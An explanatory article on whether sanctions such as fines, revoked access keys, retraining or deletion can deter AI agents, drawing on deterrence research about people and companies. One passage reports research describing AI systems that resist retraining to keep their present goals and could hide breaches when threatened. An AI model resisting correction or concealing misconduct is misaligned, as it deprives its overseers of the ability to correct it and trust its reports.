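# Punishment and sanctions for artificial agents: taking away resources or standing

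## What sanctions and punishment are

A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that a community expects its members to follow. A sanction is a loss or other burden imposed on someone for breaking a norm, such as a fine, a cancelled licence, expulsion from a professional body or a ruined reputation. People and companies follow norms partly because they could lose money, property, permission to operate or standing if they don't. Standing is a recognised position in a community, such as a membership, a registration or a good name.

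Companies now also give work to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often over many steps. An agent may hold a budget, open accounts and bargain with other agents, and it can break norms as it does so. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether the kinds of penalties used on people could work on the agent itself. But people use "penalising an AI" to mean quite different things, some of which have little to do with sanctions.

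### Norms, sanctions and punishment

Researchers who program societies of software agents have to define these terms precisely, since a computer cannot apply a vague rule. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, using a language they designed for the purpose. A program called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it misses the deadline, a separate rule checks whether Alice had an emergency and, if not, creates a fine. Another program, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and the penalty if Bob fails is removal from the system. The norm and the sanction are therefore separate rules, and whether a sanction follows a breach depends on the circumstances. Yan and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions, though the word usually means a penalty.

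Punishment is a sanction that an authority imposes and that also expresses blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) distinguishes it from sanctions such as parking tickets, which may discourage bad parking, or recover some of what it costs the city, without anyone meaning to condemn the driver.

Many later writers start from a definition by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who set it out in a 1959 essay. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, break it into five elements:

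1. Punishment involves pain or some other consequence that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It answers an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it, and do so intentionally.
5. The authority behind it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

The list does not mention blame, although words like "offence" imply some. Coverdale and Wringe note in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments* that some philosophers find the definition too loose because they think censure is essential to punishment.

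A fine after a criminal conviction meets all five conditions. Harsh treatment by neighbours does not, and neither does a civil penalty. On this definition, most measures an online platform might take against a misbehaving AI agent, such as suspending its account or lowering its rating, are sanctions rather than punishment, though they may work well.

### Agents, models, instances and operators

When software misbehaves, it is unclear what the word "agent" refers to. The model is the trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and memory. The operator is the person or company that runs an agent, and is often not the developer that trained the model.

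Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and calls in helpers built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the helpers no longer exist. One could count the agent and its copies as a single agent or as eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory.

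An instance's behavior depends on both its model's training and the context in which it is used. As Arbel and colleagues describe it, the initial training on text leaves a model with no particular aim beyond predicting what comes next. The developer then rewards good outputs and gives bad ones a negative reward. It also trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which makes the model more persistent in pursuing an objective. In use, an instance works from standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and any memories and tools it has. Two instances of one model can therefore behave quite differently if one is instructed to win a negotiation by any means and the other to keep a customer happy.

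Memory matters a great deal for sanctions. A person who pays a fine usually remembers it, but many agents keep nothing from one session to the next. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that an agent sanctioned in one round may therefore be unaware of it in the next. When Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss holding AI to account in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they have in mind long-running agents that remember past dealings and adapt to them. Even a good memory may not be enough. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of AI agents, points out that such an agent acts from its prompt and its profile, so a sanction may not change its behaviour if the prompt stays the same.

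### Which of Hart's elements an AI agent might fail

Abbott and Sarch open their paper with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week at an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases in 2015, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The seizure was not punishment under Hart's definition because it did not follow a conviction.

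Abbott and Sarch think almost all crimes involving AI trace back to a person, much as a rock thrown at a passer-by traces back to the thrower. In the few remaining cases, no human did anything bad enough to prosecute, so the AI system is the only possible offender. It is an awkward candidate for punishment. According to Pomona College's *Hart’s Combined Theory*, Hart thought punishment fair only if people have the opportunity to avoid it, which limits it to voluntary acts by the mentally competent. Abbott and Sarch reply that courts could infer something like intention from behaviour. For example, a self-driving car would count as intending to hit a pedestrian if it looked for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly. They admit that proving this could be prohibitively expensive.

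The definition of punishment also requires a consequence that is "normally" considered unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch accept that AI systems have no experiences, so nothing hurts them, but argue that the word "normally" means a punishment need not be unpleasant to the one punished. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison to further his political agenda, and imprisoning him was still punishment because people normally find prison unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch also consider whether it is enough to set back an AI system's interests, even if it feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can go well or badly for a plant, given how plants of its kind live, and a program with functions to perform might have interests in that limited sense. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that interests require desires and beliefs, which would exclude plants and, as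 Abbott and Sarch read him, AI systems.

The argument from "normally" is rather legalistic, since it justifies the word "punishment" without showing that the treatment affects the system. For changing an agent's behaviour, it is more useful to ask whether the agent loses something it needs for its goals. This question applies even to a system that feels nothing.

Hart's fourth element requires that a human being administer the penalty. If a platform's software detects a breach and deducts a fine, or if another program applies the fine, as Bob does, no human being administers it, at least not directly. Such a fine would not meet Hart's definition even if the offender were human.

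### What a sanction is for

Section 718 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015) lists the usual purposes of a criminal sentence, which are to denounce unlawful conduct, deter the offender and others, separate offenders from society where necessary, help to rehabilitate them, provide for reparation, and promote a sense of responsibility. Most of these purposes also apply to sanctions outside the criminal courts. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) collect penalties for human cartels, including the truck makers' fine and the World Bank ban below, and consider how they might apply to AI agents that collude. Several of the AI examples involve a bond, money that an agent or its operator deposits in advance and forfeits if the agent breaks a rule.

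| Purpose | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring the offender | A driver pays a speeding fine and slows down afterwards | A marketplace keeps part of an agent's bond over a false listing, and the agent, with the loss in its memory, lists honestly next time |
| Deterring others | The European Commission fines truck makers 2.93 billion euros for running a cartel, and other manufacturers take note | The marketplace announces the forfeited bond to every agent trading there |
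| Incapacitation | The World Bank bars a company from its projects for two years | A platform shuts off the channel through which an agent colluded |
| Reform | A prisoner learns a trade | An operator rewrites the instructions that led to the false listing |
| Compensation | A court orders a vandal to pay for the window | The bond goes to the customer whom the agent misled |
| Expressing blame | A court declares a defendant guilty | A subordinate agent refuses a request and records its disapproval |

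Deterrence prevents violations by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain. Incapacitation prevents them by removing the offender's ability to commit them, whatever the offender wants. Punishments for people often do both, as a prison sentence does, but with AI agents it is easy to have one without the other. For forgetful agents, Johnson gives up on teaching through punishment and has the system enforce the restriction, which is incapacitation.

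The "others" whom a sanction deters need not be AI agents. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch doubted that AI systems would respond to punishment, but thought that destroying a harmful one could still influence its developers, owners and users, who would lose the income from it. A sanction can also compensate victims, even if the offender is a thing that cannot mind being sanctioned. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for the harm it caused.

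Expressing blame is the purpose of punishment whose effect on an AI agent is hardest to judge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) bases its proposal on a band of hunters whose members, even the lowest-ranking, sanctioned one of their own, Cephu, until he rejoined the group. It proposes that everyone who deals with an offending AI agent should reduce its standing in proportion to the breach and restore it after the agent has put things right. Language models learn from human text, so disapproval from other agents might influence them, but *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that this is unknown.

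### Training penalties, sanctions and blocks

During training, the developer's software scores a model's output. If the reward is negative, the software adjusts the model's weights to make similar outputs less likely. The model gets no warning and never has to decide whether a breach is worth the risk. It may also learn something the developer didn't intend. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but treats the bedroom as allowed.

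A sanction on a deployed agent changes the agent's circumstances, such as its balance, permissions or rating, but not its weights. To deter the agent, it must influence the agent's choices. Arbel and colleagues argue that this requires only that the penalty actually hinders the agent's goals and that the agent learns of it while operating, so the agent need not have been trained to respect it.

A block makes the prohibited action impossible, as when payment software rejects every transfer above $500. Yan and colleagues call this "regimented" enforcement, in contrast to "regulated" enforcement, where an agent can break the norm and face the consequences. A block works whatever the agent's goals are, but it leaves no room for discretion. Alice could be excused from the fine if she missed a deadline because of an emergency, whereas the $500 limit applies even in an emergency unless someone has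 written an exception.

For a person the nearest equivalents would be upbringing, a fine and a locked door.

Training and sanctions are harder to tell apart when an agent keeps learning after deployment. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and others on simulated platforms that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps revising its estimate of the reward from each action. Without a penalty, the platforms learned to collude. The researchers then built a penalty into the learning rule for any platform that priced above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as they raised the penalty. For a program like that, the fine is itself a training signal. Agents built on language models typically have parameters that stay fixed during use, so a fine reaches them as information, if at all.

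### Four cases

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions the law might use on AI agents: disabling or deregistering them, prohibiting certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. Whether any of these measures is a sanction depends on the details of the case, as four everyday examples show.

An access key is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. If the service revokes an agent's key because the agent sent spam, the revocation is a sanction. It also incapacitates the agent, which can no longer send anything with that key. If the service cancels everyone's keys once a month for security, the agent loses the same access, but this is not a sanction because it does not respond to a breach. Never issuing the agent a key is a block rather than a sanction. The threat of revocation can deter the agent only if it reaches the agent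 before the spam is sent and the agent needs the key for something.

A developer that retrains a model after an incident changes every instance that runs on the new version, including those of operators who had nothing to do with it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects to punishing whole models for a similar reason, that the penalty falls on "innocent" instances. Retraining comes closest to reform, though it does not need the offender's cooperation. However, Arbel and colleagues discuss systems that resist changes to their goals because they foresee that new goals would stop them from achieving their present ones. Such a system would have a reason to avoid retraining, so a developer who threatened it in advance could be using it as a sanction. The threat would also give the system a reason to hide the breach.

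An agent's account may be emptied by purchases, theft or a fine, but only the fine is a sanction. The fine's effect also depends on whose money it was. If the operator refills the account the next morning, the operator bears the cost and the agent loses a few hours at most. If nobody refills it, an agent that pays for its own computing time may be unable to run, in which case the fine has incapacitated it.

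Operators routinely delete instances when a task is finished. Deleting one for a breach stops that copy completely and teaches it nothing, though it might deter other instances if they were told about it. The model remains, and the operator can start a new copy with the same instructions almost immediately. Deletion may also do little to set back the instance's own goals. Arbel and colleagues observe that if all instances of a model shared the same goals, ending one conversation would leave many others to pursue them.

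## How losing resources deters people and companies

Most of what researchers know about how the threat of loss deters comes from studying people and companies. Much of that research starts from an equation in the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offence as a choice that a person makes by weighing what they stand to gain against what they may lose.

### Becker's model

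Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In this model, different costs and benefits are enough to make someone a criminal, even if their motives are the same as other people's.

Call the gain from the offence Y, including any satisfaction that isn't money. The probability of conviction is p, and f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money. Writing U for utility, the number that stands for how well an outcome serves someone's goals, the expected utility of the offence is:

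EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

The first term covers the case where a court convicts the offender, who keeps the gain but pays the penalty. The second covers the case where the offender escapes conviction. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff, so the formula reduces to Y − pf. If Y is the gain beyond what lawful activity would have earned, the penalty deters such a person whenever pf is larger than Y.

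Suppose a small factory can save $10,000 by dumping a load of chemical waste into a river, and the fine is $50,000.

| Chance of paying the fine | Expected cost of a $50,000 fine | Average profit from dumping | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12,500 | −$2,500 | More than $40,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $5,000 | More than $100,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $9,500 | More than $1 million |

If the government lays off inspectors and the chance of a fine drops from 25% to 10%, dumping becomes profitable even though the law hasn't changed. To make up for the lost inspectors, the fine would have to more than double. The fine needed to deter dumping is the gain from dumping divided by the chance of being fined, so it grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

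Inspectors, police and courts are expensive, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Prison is different, since somebody has to pay for the guards and the food. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, a state could keep lowering the probability of conviction (p) and raising the fine (f) in proportion, saving on enforcement without losing deterrence. In the extreme case, it would convict very few offenders and fine them enormous amounts. He thought similar budget pressures might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so harshly while convicting so few offenders. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is too severe.

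Not everyone is risk-neutral. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine and a 20% chance of a $50,000 fine cost the same on average, but a cautious person fears the first more and someone who enjoys risk fears the second more. Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, and the early statistical work that Becker cited supported this belief. In his model, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk. That assumption makes the model fit the evidence but also makes it harder to refute, since a suitable taste for risk can explain almost any pattern of responses.

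### Certainty and severity

Later research supports the judges. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of imprisonment that he finds convincing, and their results are mixed.

In one randomised trial, threatening people who owed court-ordered fines with a short spell in jail if they still didn't pay was highly effective. In California, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies risked 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offence. According to Nagin, the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

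In the other three cases, researchers found no effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes made no visible difference to homicide in Richmond, Virginia. Offending in Florida did not drop measurably at 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of majority rated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but the offending they reported did not convincingly change.

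Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people, if any. Introducing a short, nearly certain penalty where there was none seems to matter much more.

The evidence on policing is stronger. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and street crimes such as robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which visible patrols do less to deter, rose less. When terrorism alerts brought more police to the Mall in Washington, D.C., crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses and junctions, and calls about crime dropped by 6% to 13% compared with similar places.

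The principle Nagin draws from this is narrower than the judges'. The chance of being punished is the product of four probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings charges, that a court convicts, and that the court imposes a sanction. In Becker's equation it makes no difference which of these goes up, but almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the first, the chance of being caught. One likely reason is that people who are arrested already lose the good opinion of friends, family and employers, whatever happens in court.

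The penalty still matters, although NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a leaflet from the US Justice Department's research agency, describes the certainty of capture as "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. The people who owed fines paid because they expected to be jailed if they didn't. Being caught without any unpleasant consequence would be unlikely to deter anyone for long.

Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a large expansion of Denmark's DNA register, which made repeat offenders easier to identify. They found that adding someone to the register cut reoffending over the following year by up to 42%, and estimated that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. That is a large response, though it comes from people who already had a criminal charge.

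Some criminologists think that statistical studies understate the effect of severity. Becker's equation multiplies the penalty by the probability of punishment, so a study that estimates the two effects separately can miss the effect of severity. If the chance of a fine is 1%, raising the fine by $10,000 adds only $100 to the expected cost, so behaviour is unlikely to change much.

Most of this evidence is about prison and street crime, so it only partly applies to fines. One difference is timing. Some people would rather get a prison sentence over with, but paying a fine later is always better than paying it now. Court delays therefore make fines a weaker deterrent, but may not have the same effect on prison sentences.

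### When people fine each other

For decades, economists have studied how ordinary people fine one another in an experiment called the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, reported that players punished free riders heavily even though it cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell short of the group's, the heavier the punishment.

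The usual version of the public goods game has four players with 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute all of theirs earns 44. Since a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to its owner, a selfish player contributes nothing.

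In the version with punishment, players see what the others gave and can then spend tokens to fine each other. Every token spent takes three from the target. The free rider in the example gained 12 tokens, so the other players can cancel the gain by spending four between them.

A selfish player would not spend his own money to fine people he will never meet again. To test this, the same two economists published another experiment in 2002 that reshuffled the groups after every round, so that no one met the same person twice. About 84% of the 240 students still punished somebody at least once in six rounds. Most of the fines came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Contributions rose when students could fine each other and fell when they could not.

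This looked fairly general among people until *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. A selection of the cities shows how far the results differed.

| City | Average contribution without fines (out of 20) | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
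| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and the other five showed no significant change. Fines also reduce the gain from higher contributions, because each token spent on a fine destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

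The differences arose mainly because some players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities players fined generous contributors as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). This makes sense, since a free rider who expects a fine either way has little reason to contribute more.

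Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had fined them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors, and players fined in one round tended to spend more on antisocial punishment in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where courts and police work less well and where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students are too few to show much about why, but the pattern counts against the idea that private fines are a good substitute for weak courts.

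### Do people punish outside the laboratory?

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues studied similar questions in 15 very diverse populations. Some people in every population were willing to pay to punish others, though the amounts varied widely.

These were experiments, however, and a game that offers people the option of punishing may prompt them to use it. In some designs the participant has nothing else to decide. The philosopher Francesco Guala made a broader objection in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He reviewed the anthropological literature and found plenty of punishment in small societies, but little that resembled the laboratory version, in which one person gives up something of their own to penalise another. People gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them, or act against them as a group, all of which requires little from each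 person involved.

In *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis describe an experiment on whether passengers in the Athens metro enforce social norms. Actors dropped litter or blocked the left side of the escalator in front of other passengers, and most of the time nobody objected.

So the games are better evidence about how people respond to fines than about how often people will bother to impose them. A community that relies on volunteers to punish may have very few of them.

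### The day-care fine

A fine sometimes had no effect in the public goods game, and at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, more parents came late after a fine was introduced. Gneezy and Rustichini counted the parents who arrived after closing time at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998 (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

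In the six centres the average number of late arrivals was 8.0 a week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. In the comparison centres it fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then to 8.3.

On a simple reading of Becker, this should not happen. Detection was certain, because a teacher had to stay with the child, and lateness had become more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the contract had never specified what would happen to parents who came late. A parent might have thought the owner would tolerate it a few times and then do something drastic, such as expel the child. From the announcement, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Over the next few weeks they tested this, found it was true, and came late more often. When the fine ended, they had no reason to forget what they had learned.

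If this is right, parents may have been making Becker's calculation all along, and the fine lowered the penalty they expected. On another reading, parents used to feel guilty about imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned a favour into a service they could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe this as turning the extra care into a commodity. The data don't show which reading is correct. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked on either reading.

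Not everyone trusts this famous study. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Econlib quoted in 2005, looked into how the researchers had collected the data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers.

The 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) includes a seventh centre that imposed the fine, where lateness did not rise. The published article leaves this centre out and attributes the exclusion of two centres to incomplete records. Including the seventh centre doesn't change the conclusion, because the average still rises from 7.8 late arrivals a week to 14.9.

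Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, partly in response to Rubinstein. They again used ten centres, this time over 18 weeks. They kept records for each family, and the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness went up again when the fine began and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had already been late most often.

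Fines for late parents can work, as one did in a French city's municipal day-care centres. The city involved parents in the decision and told them how late collection affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort. The scheme differed from fines that failed in so many ways that it is impossible to say which differences mattered, but parents there had no reason to think that a small charge was the worst penalty they faced.

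### Small fines that can grow

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities where small fines worked. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared groups that had managed a shared pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. One feature of the groups that lasted was what she called graduated sanctions, in which the first penalty was light and later ones depended on how serious the offence was and on the circumstances.

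Margaret McKean studied Japanese villages that shared mountain land for fodder, timber and thatch. The village headman set the day when harvesting could begin. Villages appointed detectives, who patrolled on horseback in pairs. They could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules, and they kept both for themselves. The village also confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay a further fine to get his tools and horse back. These fines ranged from trivial to very high. The village could ostracize the worst offenders and, as a last resort, banish them.

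The detectives also used judgement. One of them caught about thirty people, some from leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable gardens before opening day. The headman had set the day late, and they would have lost their crops if they had waited. The offenders made a donation to the village school instead of handing over the usual sake.

A light penalty can work even though, by Becker's calculation, it is often less than the gain from breaking the rule. According to Ostrom, this is because most villagers were willing to keep the rules as long as others did. An offender who received a small fine could see that the detectives were doing their job, and so that other people were probably not getting away with it either. A ruinous fine for someone who had broken a rule in an emergency would have caused resentment. Repeat offenders knew that the penalties would rise.

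We cannot tell from her cases how much graduated penalties contributed to the success. The same villages had regular patrols, rules the users had made themselves, and neighbours who expected to live side by side for life. The villages could also rely on offenders having something to lose, such as a horse.

### Offenders who cannot pay

A fine may fail to deter an offender who cannot afford to pay it. Suppose the factory in the earlier example has just $60,000 in total assets. With a 10% chance of conviction, only a fine of more than $100,000 would deter dumping. Even if a court imposes a fine of a million dollars, the factory can lose no more than $60,000, so its expected loss is at most $6,000 and dumping is still profitable.

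Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay what a court would order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm that can't pay for all the accidental harm it might cause has too little reason to take precautions, because it won't bear the full loss. For the same reason, it takes on too many dangerous activities. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance, since the premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

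Raising the penalty doesn't solve this problem. Better detection helps up to a point. The factory with $60,000 would stop dumping if the chance of conviction rose above about 17%. The other remedies concern assets. A government can require minimum capital, insurance, or a bond like those proposed for AI agents.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas began to require oil and gas producers to put up financial security, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some of the small firms had evidently been profitable partly because they could leave others to pay for the clean-up.

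### Do fines deter companies?

The evidence that Becker's model fits companies is patchy, even though they seem like ideal subjects for it. A company exists largely to make money, keeps accounts and employs people to estimate risks.

Some of the best evidence that fines deter companies comes from pollution. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they saw that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other measures that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect.

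The evidence for deterrence is weaker for other kinds of corporate crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a research review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found little sign that legal penalties alone make much difference. Combining measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked better.

Companies may form cartels because the expected penalties are too small to deter them, not because they misunderstand the incentives. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande compared what American cartels could expect to gain with what they could expect to lose in fines, damages and prison terms, allowing for the chance of never being caught. They estimated that total penalties were between 9% and 21% of the level needed to protect potential victims properly.

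It may not be possible to fine a company enough to deter it. The legal scholar John Coffee pointed out in 1981 that if a company stands to gain $1 million and has a 25% chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than $4 million will deter it, and the company may not have $4 million. He called this the deterrence trap. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but in businesses that aren't poor. Governments also hesitate to ruin a large employer. The European Union, for example, caps its cartel fines at 10% of a company's yearly turnover.

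The model also treats the company as one decision-maker, but in practice the people who commit the offence are not the ones who pay for it. Shareholders bear most of a fine, and employees and customers may bear some of it too. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales, and who changes jobs before the investigation starts, may lose nothing.

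## How losing standing deters people

A community can punish an offender by refusing to trade with him, let him in or protect him. Unlike a fine, which takes something he already has, this takes away what he expects to earn or enjoy later. For most of history communities had few alternatives. Police forces and prisons are only a few hundred years old, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield notes in Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*.

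Exclusion can also deter people whom fines cannot. A trader with no savings has nothing to pay a fine with, but he may have twenty years of future business to lose.

### When exclusion outweighs the gain from cheating

Suppose honest dealing is worth v to a trader in each period, over and above what he could earn outside the community. Cheating brings a one-off extra gain, g. The trader discounts the future by a factor d, so if d is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the year after as 81 cents. If the community shuts him out for good, he loses v in every later period. In today's terms, he loses:

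dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

This happens only if the news reaches his partners, which has probability q. Exclusion therefore deters him when:

q × d × v/(1 − d) > g

With v = 10, d = 0.9 and q = 1, the left side is 90, so the trader stays honest unless a single act of cheating would bring him 90 or more. If the news gets through only half the time, q is 0.5 and the left side falls to 45, so a fraud worth 60 would be profitable.

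| Weight on next year (d) | Threat if news always arrives (q = 1) | Threat if news arrives half the time (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 495 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

This is Becker's calculation with future business in place of the fine. The result is very sensitive to d, which reflects both the trader's patience and the chance that he will still be in business next year. It is also sensitive to his alternatives. If he could earn 8 of his 10 elsewhere, v falls to 2 and the threat falls from 90 to 18.

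The formula also assumes that everyone who hears the news will join the boycott, even though joining means giving up a trading partner who may still be useful to them.

### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif offered a reason why people would join in. Starting in 1989, he published a series of articles on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt would ship goods to an agent in, say, Sicily, who sold them and sent back the proceeds. The agent could easily lie about the price or keep the money.

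According to Greif, the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, wrote to one another about how agents behaved, and all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. One of his examples is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom the traders accused of embezzlement around 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

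A merchant in Sicily had a selfish reason to join a boycott of an agent known to have cheated. An agent stays honest because he wants future work. A known cheat doesn't expect much future work from anyone, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. If everyone expects the boycott to hold, each merchant prefers to hire somebody else without being forced to.

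Edwards and Ogilvie dispute whether the coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they re-examined Greif's examples and concluded that none shows a coalition at work. They found that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but this network had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that he had always noted the use of courts, and he rejected each of their other claims.

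The disagreement matters because v depends on how many merchants stop hiring an agent who cheats. He loses one client if only the cheated merchant stops, but his livelihood if the whole coalition does. Both sides accept that an agent with a bad name could lose business and that courts played some part. The Maghribi case is therefore reasonable evidence that reputation supports trade, but poor evidence that it can replace courts.

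### Diamond dealers

More is known about the New York diamond trade, whose rules the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein examined in detail in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers there made binding agreements with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", and often gave each other credit. The main trading club, the Diamond Dealers Club, had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Its members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States.

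Members had to take their disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion. The club kept an arbitration judgment secret as long as the loser paid promptly, so the threat of publicity gave a dealer who had lost a case a strong reason to pay and protect his reputation.

The club also belonged to a federation of twenty diamond exchanges around the world. A member of one could trade at all of them, and each had to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. A dealer who refused to pay in New York therefore also risked his business in other countries. The federation raised both v and q in the formula.

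The threat of exclusion can enforce a monopolist's prices as well as honest dealing. De Beers, the cartel that controlled 80% to 85% of the world's rough diamonds, offered boxes of stones to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers ten times a year, at prices they could not negotiate. A dealer who turned down his box would not be invited again. Few refused, because a place on the list almost guaranteed financial success.

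The diamond trade relies partly on the state. American courts refuse to hear disputes that members have agreed to arbitrate, which helps keep them inside the club. Bernstein also thought that private rules displace the law only where traders find it in their own interest to follow them. Diamond dealers are unusually likely to find this because they meet constantly, often belong to the same religious community and can pass the business on to their children.

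### Outlawry in Iceland

A community can withdraw protection as well as trade. *Discovering Law*, by Kerekes and Williamson, describes Iceland between 930 and 1262, when it had an assembly and courts but no coercive state. Victims prosecuted their own cases. If the court found against the accused, it usually ordered him to pay compensation, even for a killing. According to the blog Isegoria, if he refused to pay or failed to appear, the court could declare him an outlaw, and anybody could then lawfully kill him and take his property.

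Poor victims might have been too weak to pursue an offender, but they could sell the right to do so to the highest bidder, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) of a book by the legal scholar David Friedman.

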